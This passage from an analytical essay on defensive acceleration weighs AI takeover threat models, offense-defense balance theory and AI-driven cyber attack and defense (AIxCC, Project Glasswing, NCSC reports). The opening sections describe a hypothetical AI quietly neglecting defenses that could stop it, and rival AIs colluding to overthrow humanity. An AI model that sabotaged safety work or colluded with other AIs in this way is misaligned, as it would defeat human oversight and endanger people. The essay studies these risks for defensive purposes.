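Untrustworthy AIs might also design the defenses. Kokotajlo expected that they would eagerly work on many defensive projects and quietly neglect the few that could stop them. Davidson proposed asking the AI and human experts to each list the 50 most promising defenses, and being suspicious if the AI missed a great idea. An honest AI would miss some good ideas too, so testers would have to look for a pattern, such as repeatedly overlooking the very defenses that would work against AIs. Kokotajlo doubted that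 a company's staff would ever agree that such gaps proved bad intent. He conceded that he would worry less if the whole company distrusted its AI and wanted the defenses built.

For the objection to succeed as an argument that d/acc cannot prevent a takeover, four things have to be true:

- A superintelligent AI has goals that conflict with people's survival or control.
- At least one route to a takeover remains that people and their own AIs have not blocked, and the AI can find it.
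- The AI can prepare and carry out the attack before anyone detects and stops it, even if some of its attempts fail.
- No AIs of similar ability defend people effectively, either because none exist or because they side with the attacker.

Nobody can show that every route of attack is blocked, so the objection is very strong on that point. Whether the AI would have hostile goals depends on its training, which d/acc does little to affect. Buterin's program could help most with detection and the balance of power among AIs. Pathogen sensors, verified software and police forces that don't all depend on one company's AI would make an attacker more likely to be caught and give it more opponents to overcome.

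Even several rival AIs might not help, though. Lukas Finnveden, another researcher in the discussion, thought that if all of them had the wrong goals, they might overthrow humanity together and share the gains. Davidson answered that one of them might prefer to inform on the others for a reward, which people could promise through courts and contracts. Thane Ruthenis replied that humans couldn't enforce a bargain with something so much smarter than they are. Finnveden thought people would probably fail to make generous offers even if those offers would prevent a takeover.

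The defenses would still be useful. Buterin argued that even a very advanced plague would be unlikely to wipe out humanity cleanly. Kokotajlo agreed that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one in his scenario, but he still expected humanity to lose. Preventing a sudden massacre takes good filters and secure networks, but winning the war that followed would also require a country such as France to defeat an army of robots produced by the world's largest economies.

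### Stopping one technology

MIRI wants an effective worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, at least until scientists agree that they can build it safely, which it expects could take several generations of researchers. As a first step, it wants governments to track AI hardware and confine advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites, so that they could shut that work down. This "off switch" resembles Buterin's emergency switch, but MIRI would use it for decades, while Buterin would use his for a year or two.

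MIRI's proposed ban covers one technology and wouldn't restrict vaccines, reactors, rockets or solar panels, although the document doesn't discuss them. Others who oppose superintelligence are more explicit about what they want built. Physicist Anthony Aguirre's *Close the gates to an inhuman future* (2023) argues against developing superhuman general-purpose AI and in favor of more powerful and trustworthy AI tools. Kokotajlo told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers".

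Like Buterin, these advocates claim that people can hold back a particular danger and keep the rest of progress. It is unfair to accuse them of wanting a general halt because they support this ban. The ban would still have a major downside outside AI, because it would delay every cure that only a superintelligence could find. It would also have to distinguish superintelligence from powerful tools, although developers use much of the same hardware and many of the same methods for both.

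### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* draws that line in detail. Kokotajlo's group released the scenario, which it calls Plan A, on July 9, 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) summed up its prescription as slowing everything down, which fits AI research much better than the economy. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal that inspectors can verify, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the economy still roughly doubles every year during the delay. Ten years of doubling would make it about a thousand times larger.

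Under the deal, companies continue to compete and improve their AIs, up to about the most capable level they can still control. They must publish their training code and methods, a policy called total research transparency. Regulators ban the most dangerous kinds of research, and the public can examine the evidence behind each ban. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that Kokotajlo offered the plan as a minimum standard, and that people should ask whether any rival proposal leads to an outcome at least as good.

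Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, raised nine objections. He called the plan a form of central planning and argued that the worst horrors of the past came more often from governments than from companies. Letting governments tap data center networks and shut down 90% of training compute would, he argued, give them tools for repression. He also thinks people learn to make a technology safe by developing it, and that a pause at GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have left the world much worse off.

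In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project quoted Krier at length and accused him of misrepresenting the plan. It agreed with him about GPT-2, and said this was why it wanted developers to build much more capable systems before pausing. It argued that the plan would add ten years for trial and error rather than prevent it. It also said that the US president can already commandeer AI companies through the Defense Production Act or block their products with export controls, so publishing what happens inside data centers would spread power more widely.

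Several commenters found the response unfair, and one pointed out that a president who tries to use those powers suffers politically and may lose in court. That is a good reason to doubt the comparison, because officials who must fight for access each time have less power than officials with permanent taps in every large data center.

A second critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, quantified the danger. The plan would reserve the computing power of at most 100,000 H100 processors worldwide for consumer AI services that are guaranteed to keep no records, and allow up to 100 billion for services without that guarantee. If both reached their limits, about one part in a million of the world's AI use would be reliably private, in an economy where people ran their businesses and political campaigns with AI. The critique also found no procedure in the plan for settling disputes between Washington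 and Beijing, other than destroying each other's AI hardware.

One of the plan's authors replied that surveillance would be worse under most alternatives, and that the plan would still work tolerably without its ban on advanced open-weight models and with far more private computing. Those two changes would bring it much closer to d/acc. The missing procedure is harder to add, because any rule that lets one country win a dispute gives the other a reason not to sign.

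Krier's position is also closer to Buterin's than it seems from the argument. He generally wants societies to muddle through, but he thinks a narrow set of risks, such as biological weapons, justifies precaution. He and the AI Futures Project both single out particular dangers, but they disagree about whether superintelligence is one of them.

### The danger of an obedient AI

All these plans treat an AI with its own hostile goals as the main threat. Nielsen thinks this is too narrow. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), he argued that an obedient superintelligence would also be very dangerous if it obeyed someone like Vladimir Putin or the members of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to develop weapons capable of killing nearly everyone.

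Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, adds that even well-meaning scientists with a safe AI could discover something terrible by accident. In 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would stay inert. An AI that made science ten or a hundred times faster would also find such surprises faster.

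Nielsen also does not think that developers can make the AI refuse to help with dangerous work. His example is Evo 2, an openly available AI model that researchers trained on about 128,000 genomes. They left out viruses that infect humans and other organisms with complex cells, so the model is very bad at designing human viruses. But anyone with the right data could probably remove this safeguard by training the model further. Gene therapists have good reasons to do so, since they need viruses that can enter human cells and evade the immune system. The knowledge that lets a scientist make a virus safer usually also lets someone make it more harmful.

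Nielsen compares making AI safe to making matches safe. People protect houses from fire with fire-resistant materials, alarms, building codes and fire departments, not with matches that can't burn houses. As of 2014, the United States spent more than $300 billion a year on these measures, or nearly $1,000 per person. Nielsen wants the same approach to other dangers, which is very close to Buterin's position. He warns, however, that such protection depends on institutions, which don't speed up just because science does. If scientists discover a serious new danger every ten years and governments need ten years to deal with each, governments can keep up. But if AI makes discovery ten times faster and governments still deal with only one danger every ten years, nine out of ten will go unaddressed.

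For the same reason, Nielsen has doubts about merging with machines. Brain-computer interfaces might help people compete with a hostile AI, but they would also speed up the race to discover powerful technologies, and he can't tell whether they would make things better or worse overall.

His deepest worry is about "recipes for ruin", his term for cheap and simple methods by which a small group could devastate civilization. In 2023 he judged that d/acc was very sensible if no such recipes exist, but only a good start if they do, because the only protection might be that nobody learns them. He thinks people will probably find some eventually. He admits that this is an intuition, and one much more common among physicists and chemists than among economists.

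Buterin's best answer comes from Nielsen's own account, in which whether something is a recipe for ruin depends partly on what else people have built. A virus that would devastate one population may do little harm to one that is already immune. Every good defense therefore shortens the list of recipes, but it can't remove those for which no defense is possible. To keep people from discovering these, someone would have to decide which research to forbid and then check that nobody does it. Nielsen hopes that cryptography might allow such checks without giving the inspectors too much power, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA while the orders remain encrypted. Buterin's community knows how to build tools of that kind, but d/acc has no rule for deciding what to forbid.

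## Whether defensive technology can be told apart from offensive technology

Speeding up protective technologies or holding back dangerous ones requires a way to tell them apart. Buterin's test, in *d/acc*, is whether a tool is "naturally more effective" at building and protecting than at destroying. Some technologies pass easily, such as Nielsen's examples of flame-retardant building materials and safer aircraft. Air filters would also be hard to use as weapons.

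Nielsen found much less agreement about newer technologies. Some well-informed people told him that brain-computer interfaces are obviously defensive because they might help humans keep up with superintelligent machines, while others, also well informed, said they are obviously offensive because a company or government might use them to control people. Nielsen thinks this disagreement is a serious problem because projects are increasingly chosen for being labeled defensive by funders, who may create more problems than they solve if the label is wrong.

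### How a label can fail

Even vaccines, which are among the most defensive technologies, are dual-use, because an army that has vaccinated its own soldiers can spread a disease at less risk to itself. Nielsen mentions accounts of invaders who deliberately infected native populations with smallpox and relied on their own immunity. He still considers vaccines clearly protective on balance, which seems right, because the attacker also needs the disease and the victims can often get the vaccine too. Almost any useful tool can hurt someone, so classifying a technology as defensive or offensive requires comparing how much it helps defenders and attackers.

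A technology that seems protective can also turn out to be harmful decades later. Early refrigerators often used ammonia, which is poisonous. Manufacturers replaced it with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which are neither poisonous nor flammable, and anyone sorting technologies in 1930 would have called them a safety improvement. In 1974, chemists worked out that CFCs are stable enough to reach the ozone layer, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine that destroys ozone. A better definition of "defensive" would not have helped in 1930, because nobody knew that CFCs could do this.

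Other technologies help or harm depending on who holds them. Ronald Reagan's "Star Wars" program aimed to shield the United States from nuclear missiles, but many analysts thought it would make an American first strike more likely. Suppose two countries have 1,000 warheads each, and one builds a shield that stops 90% of incoming warheads. If its rival fires everything first, 100 warheads get through and the shield hardly matters. But if the country with the shield attacks first and destroys 95% of its rival's warheads on the ground, the rival has only 50 left to fire back, and five get through. The shield is therefore most useful to a country that strikes first, but a country with no missiles of its own could use it only for protection.

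*Beyond defensive technology*, a LessWrong post, gives a similar example about AI. Researchers try to make AI systems resist "jailbreaks", which are tricks that get a system to ignore its rules. This protects the public when a terrorist asks a system for help. A dictator could use the same research to protect AIs that monitor and censor the internet, leaving dissidents no way to trick them. *Beyond defensive technology* therefore defines defensive technologies as those that preserve the status quo. This definition has the advantage of covering fire sprinklers and insurance, which protect people when there is no attacker. But a technology that is defensive in this sense can still do harm if the status quo is bad.

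AI is also a general-purpose input, like electricity or steel. According to *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a single AI system can favor attackers in one field and defenders in another. Buterin can call nuclear weapons offensive and nuclear power neutral because a bomb and a reactor are different machines, but the same AI model may both write fraudulent emails and detect them. To label that model offensive or defensive, someone would have to forecast its effects in every field where it might be used and add them up.

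### The dispute over weapons

Diplomats ran into these problems long before AI. At the World Disarmament Conference in Geneva in 1932, governments agreed in principle to restrict the weapons that most favored attack. They asked committees of experts to identify those weapons, but the experts couldn't agree. Britain and the United States, which had large fleets of battleships, considered battleships defensive and submarines offensive. Countries that relied on submarines tended to say the opposite. Both sides had reasonable arguments, since a battleship can protect merchant ships or bombard a coast, but each side also obviously stood to gain if its view was accepted.

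Political scientists have long argued about whether defensive technology can be told apart from offensive technology. In 1978, Robert Jervis argued that the distinction would ease what he called the security dilemma. When a country arms to protect itself, its neighbors may feel threatened and arm too, which leaves everyone less safe. If countries could buy protection that was visibly useless for attack, their neighbors would have no reason to respond. Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, argued that war is far more likely when conquest is easy.

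Critics doubt both the labels and the predictions. Nielsen gives the example of a second-strike force, such as nuclear missiles hidden in submarines, which is hard to label. The missiles can only destroy, but they are meant to deter others from using nuclear weapons. Whether they are defensive depends on the owner's military doctrine and on how easily the owner could use them to strike first. James Fearon suggested in 1997 that easy conquest might even prevent some wars, because the outcome would be harder to predict and cautious leaders would hold back.

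Leaders can also misjudge the balance. Before 1914, many European leaders expected new technology to make wars fast and decisive, although machine guns and barbed wire had made attacking much harder. Scholars call this belief the "cult of the offensive". *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats this mistake as a warning against relying mainly on defensive technology, since peace "comes from statecraft rather than innovation". The essay still considers some defensive acceleration very promising, especially in biology. The warning applies much less there, because an air filter works regardless of what leaders believe about the balance.

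Supporters of offense-defense theory can avoid labeling weapons as offensive or defensive by measuring the balance in a whole conflict. In 1995, Sean Lynn-Jones defined the balance as how much an attacker must spend to win, relative to the defender's spending. If an attacker has to spend $3 million to defeat a defender who spends $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1. His later article, *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, described the theory as a collection of hypotheses about what happens when the balance varies. People can test these hypotheses without deciding whether a submarine is an offensive weapon.

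But the ratio is hard to observe, so some writers have looked at deaths in war instead and been reassured by the lack of a long-run trend. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* objects that deaths don't measure the balance. Nuclear weapons, for example, made it far easier to destroy a city, yet no country has used one in war since 1945, partly because leaders fear retaliation.

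### When both sides get stronger

Lynn-Jones's definition assumes that the ratio stays the same however much the two sides spend. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argued that it often changes. A wall along half a border is nearly useless because an army can walk around it. Doubling the spending to complete the wall may therefore give far more than twice the protection. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and the Germans invaded through Belgium in 1940.

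Garfinkel and Dafoe describe each conflict with a function that gives the attacker's expected success for any levels of investment by the attacker and the defender. They then ask how that success changes as both sides invest more. In their model of a ground invasion, the attacker chooses where to strike and the defender has to guard the whole border. Suppose the border has ten crossings, each with room for 10,000 soldiers a side, and attackers lose two soldiers for every defender they overcome. If both armies have 10,000 soldiers, the defender posts 1,000 at each crossing. The attacker sends everyone to one crossing, loses 2,000 and gets 8,000 through.

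With 20,000 soldiers on each side, the attacker strikes at two crossings and gets 12,000 through. With 40,000 on each side, the number falls back to 8,000. With 50,000, nobody gets through, because each crossing has 5,000 defenders, enough to stop the 10,000 attackers who can fit there. Enlarging both armies helps the attacker at first and the defender later, even though neither army gains a new weapon.

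The defender catches up with the attacker only if it can cover every route of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a warship could do this against missiles, because interceptors sometimes miss and would get in one another's way. If each interceptor stops its missile 80% of the time, and every missile that gets past hits the ship, ten missiles against ten interceptors produce two hits on average, while 100 against 100 produce 20. Interceptors are defensive weapons by any ordinary definition, but the ship is in more danger after both sides buy more weapons.

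Garfinkel and Dafoe also apply their approach to searching for software flaws, which is dual-use because attackers want to exploit the flaws and defenders want to fix them. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and both sides use the same tool, which finds any given flaw with probability p. The attackers find 100p flaws on average. The defenders miss each of these with probability 1 − p, which leaves an average of 100p(1 − p) flaws that only the attackers know about.

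Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that defenders fix every flaw they find. In practice, companies and individuals often put off installing updates. If defenders fix only 60% of the flaws they find, attackers can use 100p(1 − 0.6p) flaws.

| Chance of finding each flaw | Usable flaws if defenders fix all they find | Usable flaws if defenders fix 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 35 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 41 |

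If defenders fix every flaw they find, improving the tool helps attackers at first and helps defenders only once the tool is strong. If they fix 60%, improvements help attackers until the tool finds about 83% of the flaws, and further improvements barely reduce the number attackers can use. If they fix half or fewer, improving the tool never reduces that number. Correctly labeling the tool offensive or defensive therefore requires knowing how good it is and how fast fixes spread, both of which can change within a few years.

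Who has the tool matters even more. If defenders have the version that finds 90% of flaws, attackers have the one that finds 10%, and defenders fix everything they find, attackers have on average one usable flaw out of every 100. If the sides swap tools, attackers have 81.

The model makes several simplifying assumptions:

- What one side finds tells nothing about what the other finds. If similar tools tend to find the same flaws, defenders do better than in the table. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought that automation might have this effect.
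- Programmers add no new flaws during the search. If they do, defenders have to find flaws faster than programmers create them.
- Twice the effort finds twice as many flaws until none are left. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that diminishing returns don't change the basic pattern.

An attacker may also need only one flaw, so the nine in the bottom row of the table could still be enough for a disaster. Even if defenders fix every flaw they find, the tool has to find about 99% of all the flaws before the expected number left for attackers falls below one.

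### What planners can know

Accelerationists object more generally that no planner knows enough to choose between technologies. The economist Friedrich Hayek made the classic argument in 1945. Much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places and is scattered among millions of people. Prices let people act on this knowledge without anyone having to collect it. A committee that picks technologies loses most of this knowledge, and also needs to know things nobody has discovered yet, as with CFCs.

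Bostrom's record gives this objection some support. His 2002 list of risk-reducing technologies included superintelligence, but it also included surveillance, which Nielsen expects to increase risk by default. In 2019, Bostrom classed any geoengineering that would let individuals drastically alter the climate as dangerous, while other people see geoengineering as a possible protection against climate change. Nielsen wonders how much these judgments depend on what people happen to be worrying about. Superintelligence could look like a remedy in 2002, when far more people worried publicly about nanotechnology than about superintelligence, but by 2024 those worries had reversed.

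But Hayek's argument relies on prices, and prices leave out harm to people who take no part in the sale. Nielsen says markets handle safety well when customers bear an immediate and obvious risk. Sales of the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, never really recovered after several crashes, and rival manufacturers quickly learned to build safer jets. Refrigerator buyers had no similar reason to avoid CFCs, because almost all the damage fell on other people. The objection is therefore strong where buyers soon notice the danger, and much weaker for pandemics and most of the other dangers that worry Buterin.

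Governments already choose technologies through research grants, patents and military contracts. The objection that planners know too little to favor air filters would apply equally to fighter jets. A consistent opponent of planning would have to oppose all of this support, which few governments are likely to end.

Buterin's distrust of central planning shows that he accepts part of the objection. In his deep funding method, jurors make small comparisons, which are easier than deciding whether biotechnology as a whole is defensive. But jurors can't use knowledge that nobody has, and careful jurors in 1950 would probably have ranked CFCs highly.

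Nielsen more modestly suggests that people from different backgrounds assess each technology independently and keep reassessing it, perhaps with the help of prediction markets, and that historians study which past technologies had surprising effects. A defense against a fast-spreading pathogen has to be ready before the outbreak, so some long-range forecasting is needed. For most products, it would be reasonable to give up on such forecasts and deal with problems as they arise, which Nielsen admits is tempting.

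People who want a particular answer could distort even a good forecast. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin agreed with Wiblin that opponents of technology could misuse d/acc by always insisting that researchers should be working on something else. He added that accelerationists could misuse it too, by calling whatever they are building defensive. Countries that owned battleships made much the same claim about them in Geneva.

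### When a rough distinction is enough

In 2023, Buterin granted that some technologies would be both defensive and offensive, and that others would move from one category to the other over time. He compared "defense" with "freedom", since people disagree about whether high taxes reduce freedom or increase it by giving everyone more security, but don't conclude that freedom is a useless idea. He saw ambiguity "at the edges" as a chance to understand a principle better.

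This reply works well for a donor, who can pay for ventilation and pathogen sensors and leave the doubtful cases alone. A donor who makes a mistake usually wastes some money and can then stop paying. Clear cases are also plentiful. Buterin told Wiblin that people could push defensive technology 50 times harder than they do.

A ban needs a clearer line between defensive and offensive technology than a grant does, because researchers have to know in advance what they may do and a mistaken ban can deprive the public of a cure. Buterin conceded in the same interview that it is very hard to draw bright lines for AI, whereas the bright lines for nuclear weapons let governments set up intrusive inspections with a narrow purpose.

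His reply also assumes that the unclear cases are marginal. Many of d/acc's unclear cases are, but AI and brain-computer interfaces are central to Buterin's plan for superintelligence and are among the hardest technologies to classify. Labeling either technology as a whole "defensive" or "offensive" is of almost no use.

### Projects, uses and access

Defensive technology is much easier to tell apart from offensive technology when people judge specific projects rather than whole fields. A funder can pay for a vaccine and refuse to pay for experiments that make a virus spread more easily, without deciding whether virology as a whole is defensive. Nielsen suggests asking who will own a brain-computer interface, how secure it will be, whether it has an open-source version and whether a single failure could bring it down. An engineer can answer these questions about a particular device much more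 easily than anyone can predict what all such devices will do to society.

The law often restricts harmful uses of a tool instead of the tool itself. For example, it lets people own kitchen knives but punishes them for stabbing someone. Buterin's proposal to make users liable for harm they cause with AI works the same way, and it doesn't require lawmakers to predict whether a model will do more good than harm. But a lawsuit comes after the damage, so it is a much better remedy for fraud than for a plague. *Beyond defensive technology* considers building the restriction into the tool, such as autonomous weapons that stop working if a country uses them to provoke an unjust conflict. However, the post says organizations are very unlikely to accept a weapon that might switch itself off.

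Access rules set who gets a tool and when, instead of classifying the tool itself as defensive or offensive. Suppose a company has built a tool that finds 90% of software flaws, and a program has 100 of them. If the company releases the tool to everyone at once and defenders fix 60% of the flaws they find, attackers can use the tool to find about 41 of those that remain. If defenders get the same tool first and have time to fix 95% of what they find, attackers can find only about 13 once they get it.

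Buterin discussed with Wiblin two other ways to distinguish among AI models. A law could exempt any model that runs on ordinary consumer hardware, or it could regulate models according to their training data, with fewer rules for a model trained on legal contracts than for one trained on virus genomes. British officials had responded well to the idea of regulating by scale. An inspector can check a model's size or training data without first deciding whether AI favors attackers, though someone could still retrain an open model on other data.

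Giving defenders a head start also requires someone to decide who counts as a defender. A hospital's security team clearly counts, but an intelligence agency that protects its own country's networks and breaks into those of other countries is as hard to classify as any dual-use technology.

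## Whether AI favors attackers or defenders in computer security

Computer security offers the most direct evidence on whether giving defenders a head start works, because companies and governments have tried it there. Much of the contest between attackers and defenders is over vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an outsider make software do something its owner did not intend. An attacker has to find a flaw and then build an exploit, a working method of using it. A defender has to find the flaw, write a patch to fix it, and get the patch onto every machine that runs the software.

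### A contest in automatic repair

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 to see how much of the defender's work machines could do alone. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the final of August 2025, which seven of the original 42 teams reached. Each team's system worked without human help for about 143 hours on 53 tasks based on real open-source programs. The organizers wrote most of the flaws in these programs, modeling them on old ones, so that the AI models could not have seen them in training.

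A system first looked for an input that made the program crash or misbehave. All the teams used fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of varied inputs, and most also had language models read the code and suggest where a flaw might be. The system then wrote a patch, which counted only if it removed the flaw and the program still worked. A patch earned up to six points, while proof of a flaw earned at most two. Late answers lost up to half their points.

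According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the teams together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% at the semifinal a year earlier. The teams took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch and spent about $152 per successful task, though a task could be as small as judging whether a bug report was correct. Total spending was $359,000, according to the DARPA slides in Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. That comes to about $8,300 per planted flaw patched, a figure that is so high partly because seven teams worked on the same problems.

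The tasks were easier than ordinary security work in some ways. The organizers supplied small programs that fed inputs into the code, which gave every system a place to start. Nearly half the planted flaws were in recent changes of about 1,400 lines or fewer, so the systems did not have to search whole programs for them. The teams also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. They wrote patches for 11, all in Java programs, but for none of the six in C, the main language of most operating systems.

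The final showed that machines can repair some software quickly and cheaply, which was far from obvious in 2023. It could not show whether attackers or defenders would win in practice, because nobody was attacking the programs during the contest and nobody had to install the patches. The finalists later competed for bonuses by checking software in everyday use, and they had found 83 more flaws by March 2026, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

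### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking to release to the public. Instead, it gave the model to about 50 organizations that build or maintain important software, through Project Glasswing. A month later, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

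Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. It published figures for each stage of the work as of May 22.

| High- or critical-severity flaws in open-source projects | Number |
|---|---|
| Flaws the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Flaws from that group that people had checked | 1,752 |
| Checked flaws that were real | 1,587 |
| Checked flaws that really were high or critical | 1,094 |
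| Flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Reported flaws that maintainers had patched | 75 |

The 530 flaws include some that maintainers had asked to receive unchecked. If the unchecked flaws were confirmed at the same rate as the checked ones, the scan's total so far would be nearly 3,900 serious flaws. Maintainers had patched 75 of them about six weeks after the program began. At that pace, patching the rest would take more than six years.

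The pace of patching was bound to improve, since many maintainers had only just received the reports and convention gives them 90 days before anyone publishes a flaw. Anthropic also thought it had missed some patches that maintainers made quietly. But it conceded that too few people were available to do the work. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked it to report flaws more slowly. Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, but the true figure is longer if that average covers only flaws that had already been patched, as seems likely.

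According to the Cloud Security Alliance, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws, including less serious ones, and confirmed patches for 97, or 6%. In the simple model of flaw discovery, that is far below the 50% that defenders must exceed to benefit from a tool that attackers also have.

Businesses did much better at patching their own code. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool patched over 2,100 flaws using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy. They could tell their own engineers to fix the flaws, whereas a stranger who finds a flaw in a volunteer's project has to write a report, persuade the volunteer that the report is correct, and wait for a fix.

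In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the program "a fantastic PR move", noted that almost nothing had been patched, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. In September, the security company VulnCheck found that Anthropic had updated its public list of flaws only twice in five months and that the data had many discrepancies, although VulnCheck considered AI very useful for finding flaws. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of a flaw until people have installed the patch, but that reason doesn't apply to the number of flaws maintainers have fixed, which would help outsiders judge the program and give attackers almost no information.

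### How far ahead the defenders were

Defenders' head start lasts only until attackers get a similar model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 tests, mostly of building exploits, and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% range of three to 13 months, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. In May, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) had reported outside tests suggesting that a specialized version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was just as powerful as Mythos. Epoch AI attributed some such results to the use of an earlier version of Mythos, and to tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum. Either way, the lead was only months, and perhaps only weeks.

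It is less clear that Mythos was much better at finding flaws. In April, the number of serious flaws on public record at 21 large organizations was 142% above its 2025 level, and in May it was 262% above. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models, and a large search with an older model might have found many of the same flaws. The startup AISLE reported that some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a data-transfer program that had been heavily audited and already scanned by other AI tools.

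If Epoch AI is right, Anthropic withheld mainly the ability to build exploits, which attackers need more than defenders do. Defenders also benefit from this ability, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real, so no one has to check. But they might have gotten much of the model's other benefits by spending the same money on older models. The restriction probably did more to slow attackers than to speed up defenders, at least until rival models arrived.

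### The attacks of autumn 2026

David Chismon, chief technology officer for architecture at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned in September that AI would help attackers more than defenders for the time being. Martin (2026) summarizes his reasoning in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An attacker's AI gets immediate feedback on whether an exploit worked, so it can keep trying until one does. A defender's AI gets no such feedback, because a quiet network may be secure or may already have an intruder in it. A failed attack also does the attacker little harm, while a bad patch or firewall rule can shut down the business it was meant to protect. Defenders therefore want a person to approve each change, which slows them down.

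When Chismon wrote this, software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. In early November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said the Linux project had patched more than a thousand flaws in the core of its operating system in one month, but he expected an "unprecedented rise" in incidents (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

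*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency announced the rise on November 24. Since September, organizations in several sectors had reported attacks by people using AI agents, which search a target's systems exhaustively, learn from their failures and cost little to run. Attackers reportedly used one such agent to breach the European Commission in October. Programmers had originally built the agents so that organizations could test their own defenses. The attackers ran them on cheap open models or illegally resold model access, so withholding the strongest model did not stop them.

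The agency also found that none of the weaknesses they used were new, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Officials mean measures such as installing updates, requiring a second proof of identity at login and not leaving passwords or keys where strangers can find them.

Attackers had not found a way around careful defenders, which is reassuring, but AI could still greatly increase the number of victims. Careless organizations used to be protected partly by how long it took anyone to notice them. If one organization in 100 has left a key exposed, a criminal who checks 100 by hand will find one on average, while a criminal who uses AI to check 100,000 will find about 1,000.

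The NCSC did not say how many attacks there were, and it could describe only detected ones. The AI tools are noisy and therefore easy to spot, so its account may leave out quieter attacks. Some organizations also cannot fully follow its advice. As Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns* points out, some old equipment no longer receives updates, and the only remedy is to replace it or pay for renewed support.

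The finding may also soon be out of date. On December 1, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two AI models had just broken through the hardest practice network at Britain's AI Security Institute, where testers had planted no flaws. The attackers that autumn were using much weaker AI. If models like these become cheap, good practice will still stop attacks that rely on carelessness, but it may not stop those that exploit flaws known only to the attacker.

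### Proof instead of patches

Formal verification can show that no flaws of certain kinds remain in a program, which patching cannot do. Programmers write a specification, a precise statement of what the software must and must not do, and then a mathematical proof that the code meets it. A small program checks every step of the proof. The proof covers all possible inputs, whereas testing covers only those that someone tries. If programmers have proved that a program can never write outside its own memory, then no input can make it do so, and a better AI will not find one.

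The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which Australian researchers verified in 2009. DARPA later had engineers install it on an unmanned helicopter and gave professional hackers access to one part of the flight computer. The hackers could not get from there into the parts that flew the aircraft.

The obstacle has been the amount of work a proof takes. seL4 had about 8,700 lines of C, and its proof took about 200,000 lines and 20 person-years. Wireshark, a network traffic analyzer that DARPA used in its final, has 4.9 million lines. Verifying it at the same rate would take about 11,000 person-years, and that estimate is optimistic because Wireshark's programmers didn't design it to be verified.

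AI could greatly lower that cost. In November 2026, Claude wrote results on cryptography, and a computer has checked their proofs. Writing long proofs about software is similar work. It also suits AI for the same reason that Chismon says attacking does, since the checker shows at once whether a proof is valid. A defender can let an AI try a million times without risking a live system, and needs to trust only the checker and the specification, not the AI. Of all the defenses in this field, verified software would benefit most from AI and be weakened least when attackers get the same AI.

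But a proof covers only what the specification describes. For example, researchers had proved important properties of the protocol that secures Wi-Fi, but in 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens found a serious weakness in it that arose when a device installed the same key twice. The proofs had not modeled that step. Most proofs also assume that the hardware works as its manual describes. In 2018, researchers showed that many common processors leaked secrets through the timing of their operations, even when the software was correct.

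Verification would also have done little against the attacks that the NCSC saw in the autumn. If an employee leaves a password in a public file, verified software will still admit anyone who uses it. Even a perfect implementation of an encryption method is no safer than the mathematics behind the method. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library on billions of devices, that would have let an attacker impersonate a bank's website. That flaw was in the code and has since been patched, but a flaw in the mathematics would require users to replace the encryption method.

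### The cryptographic findings

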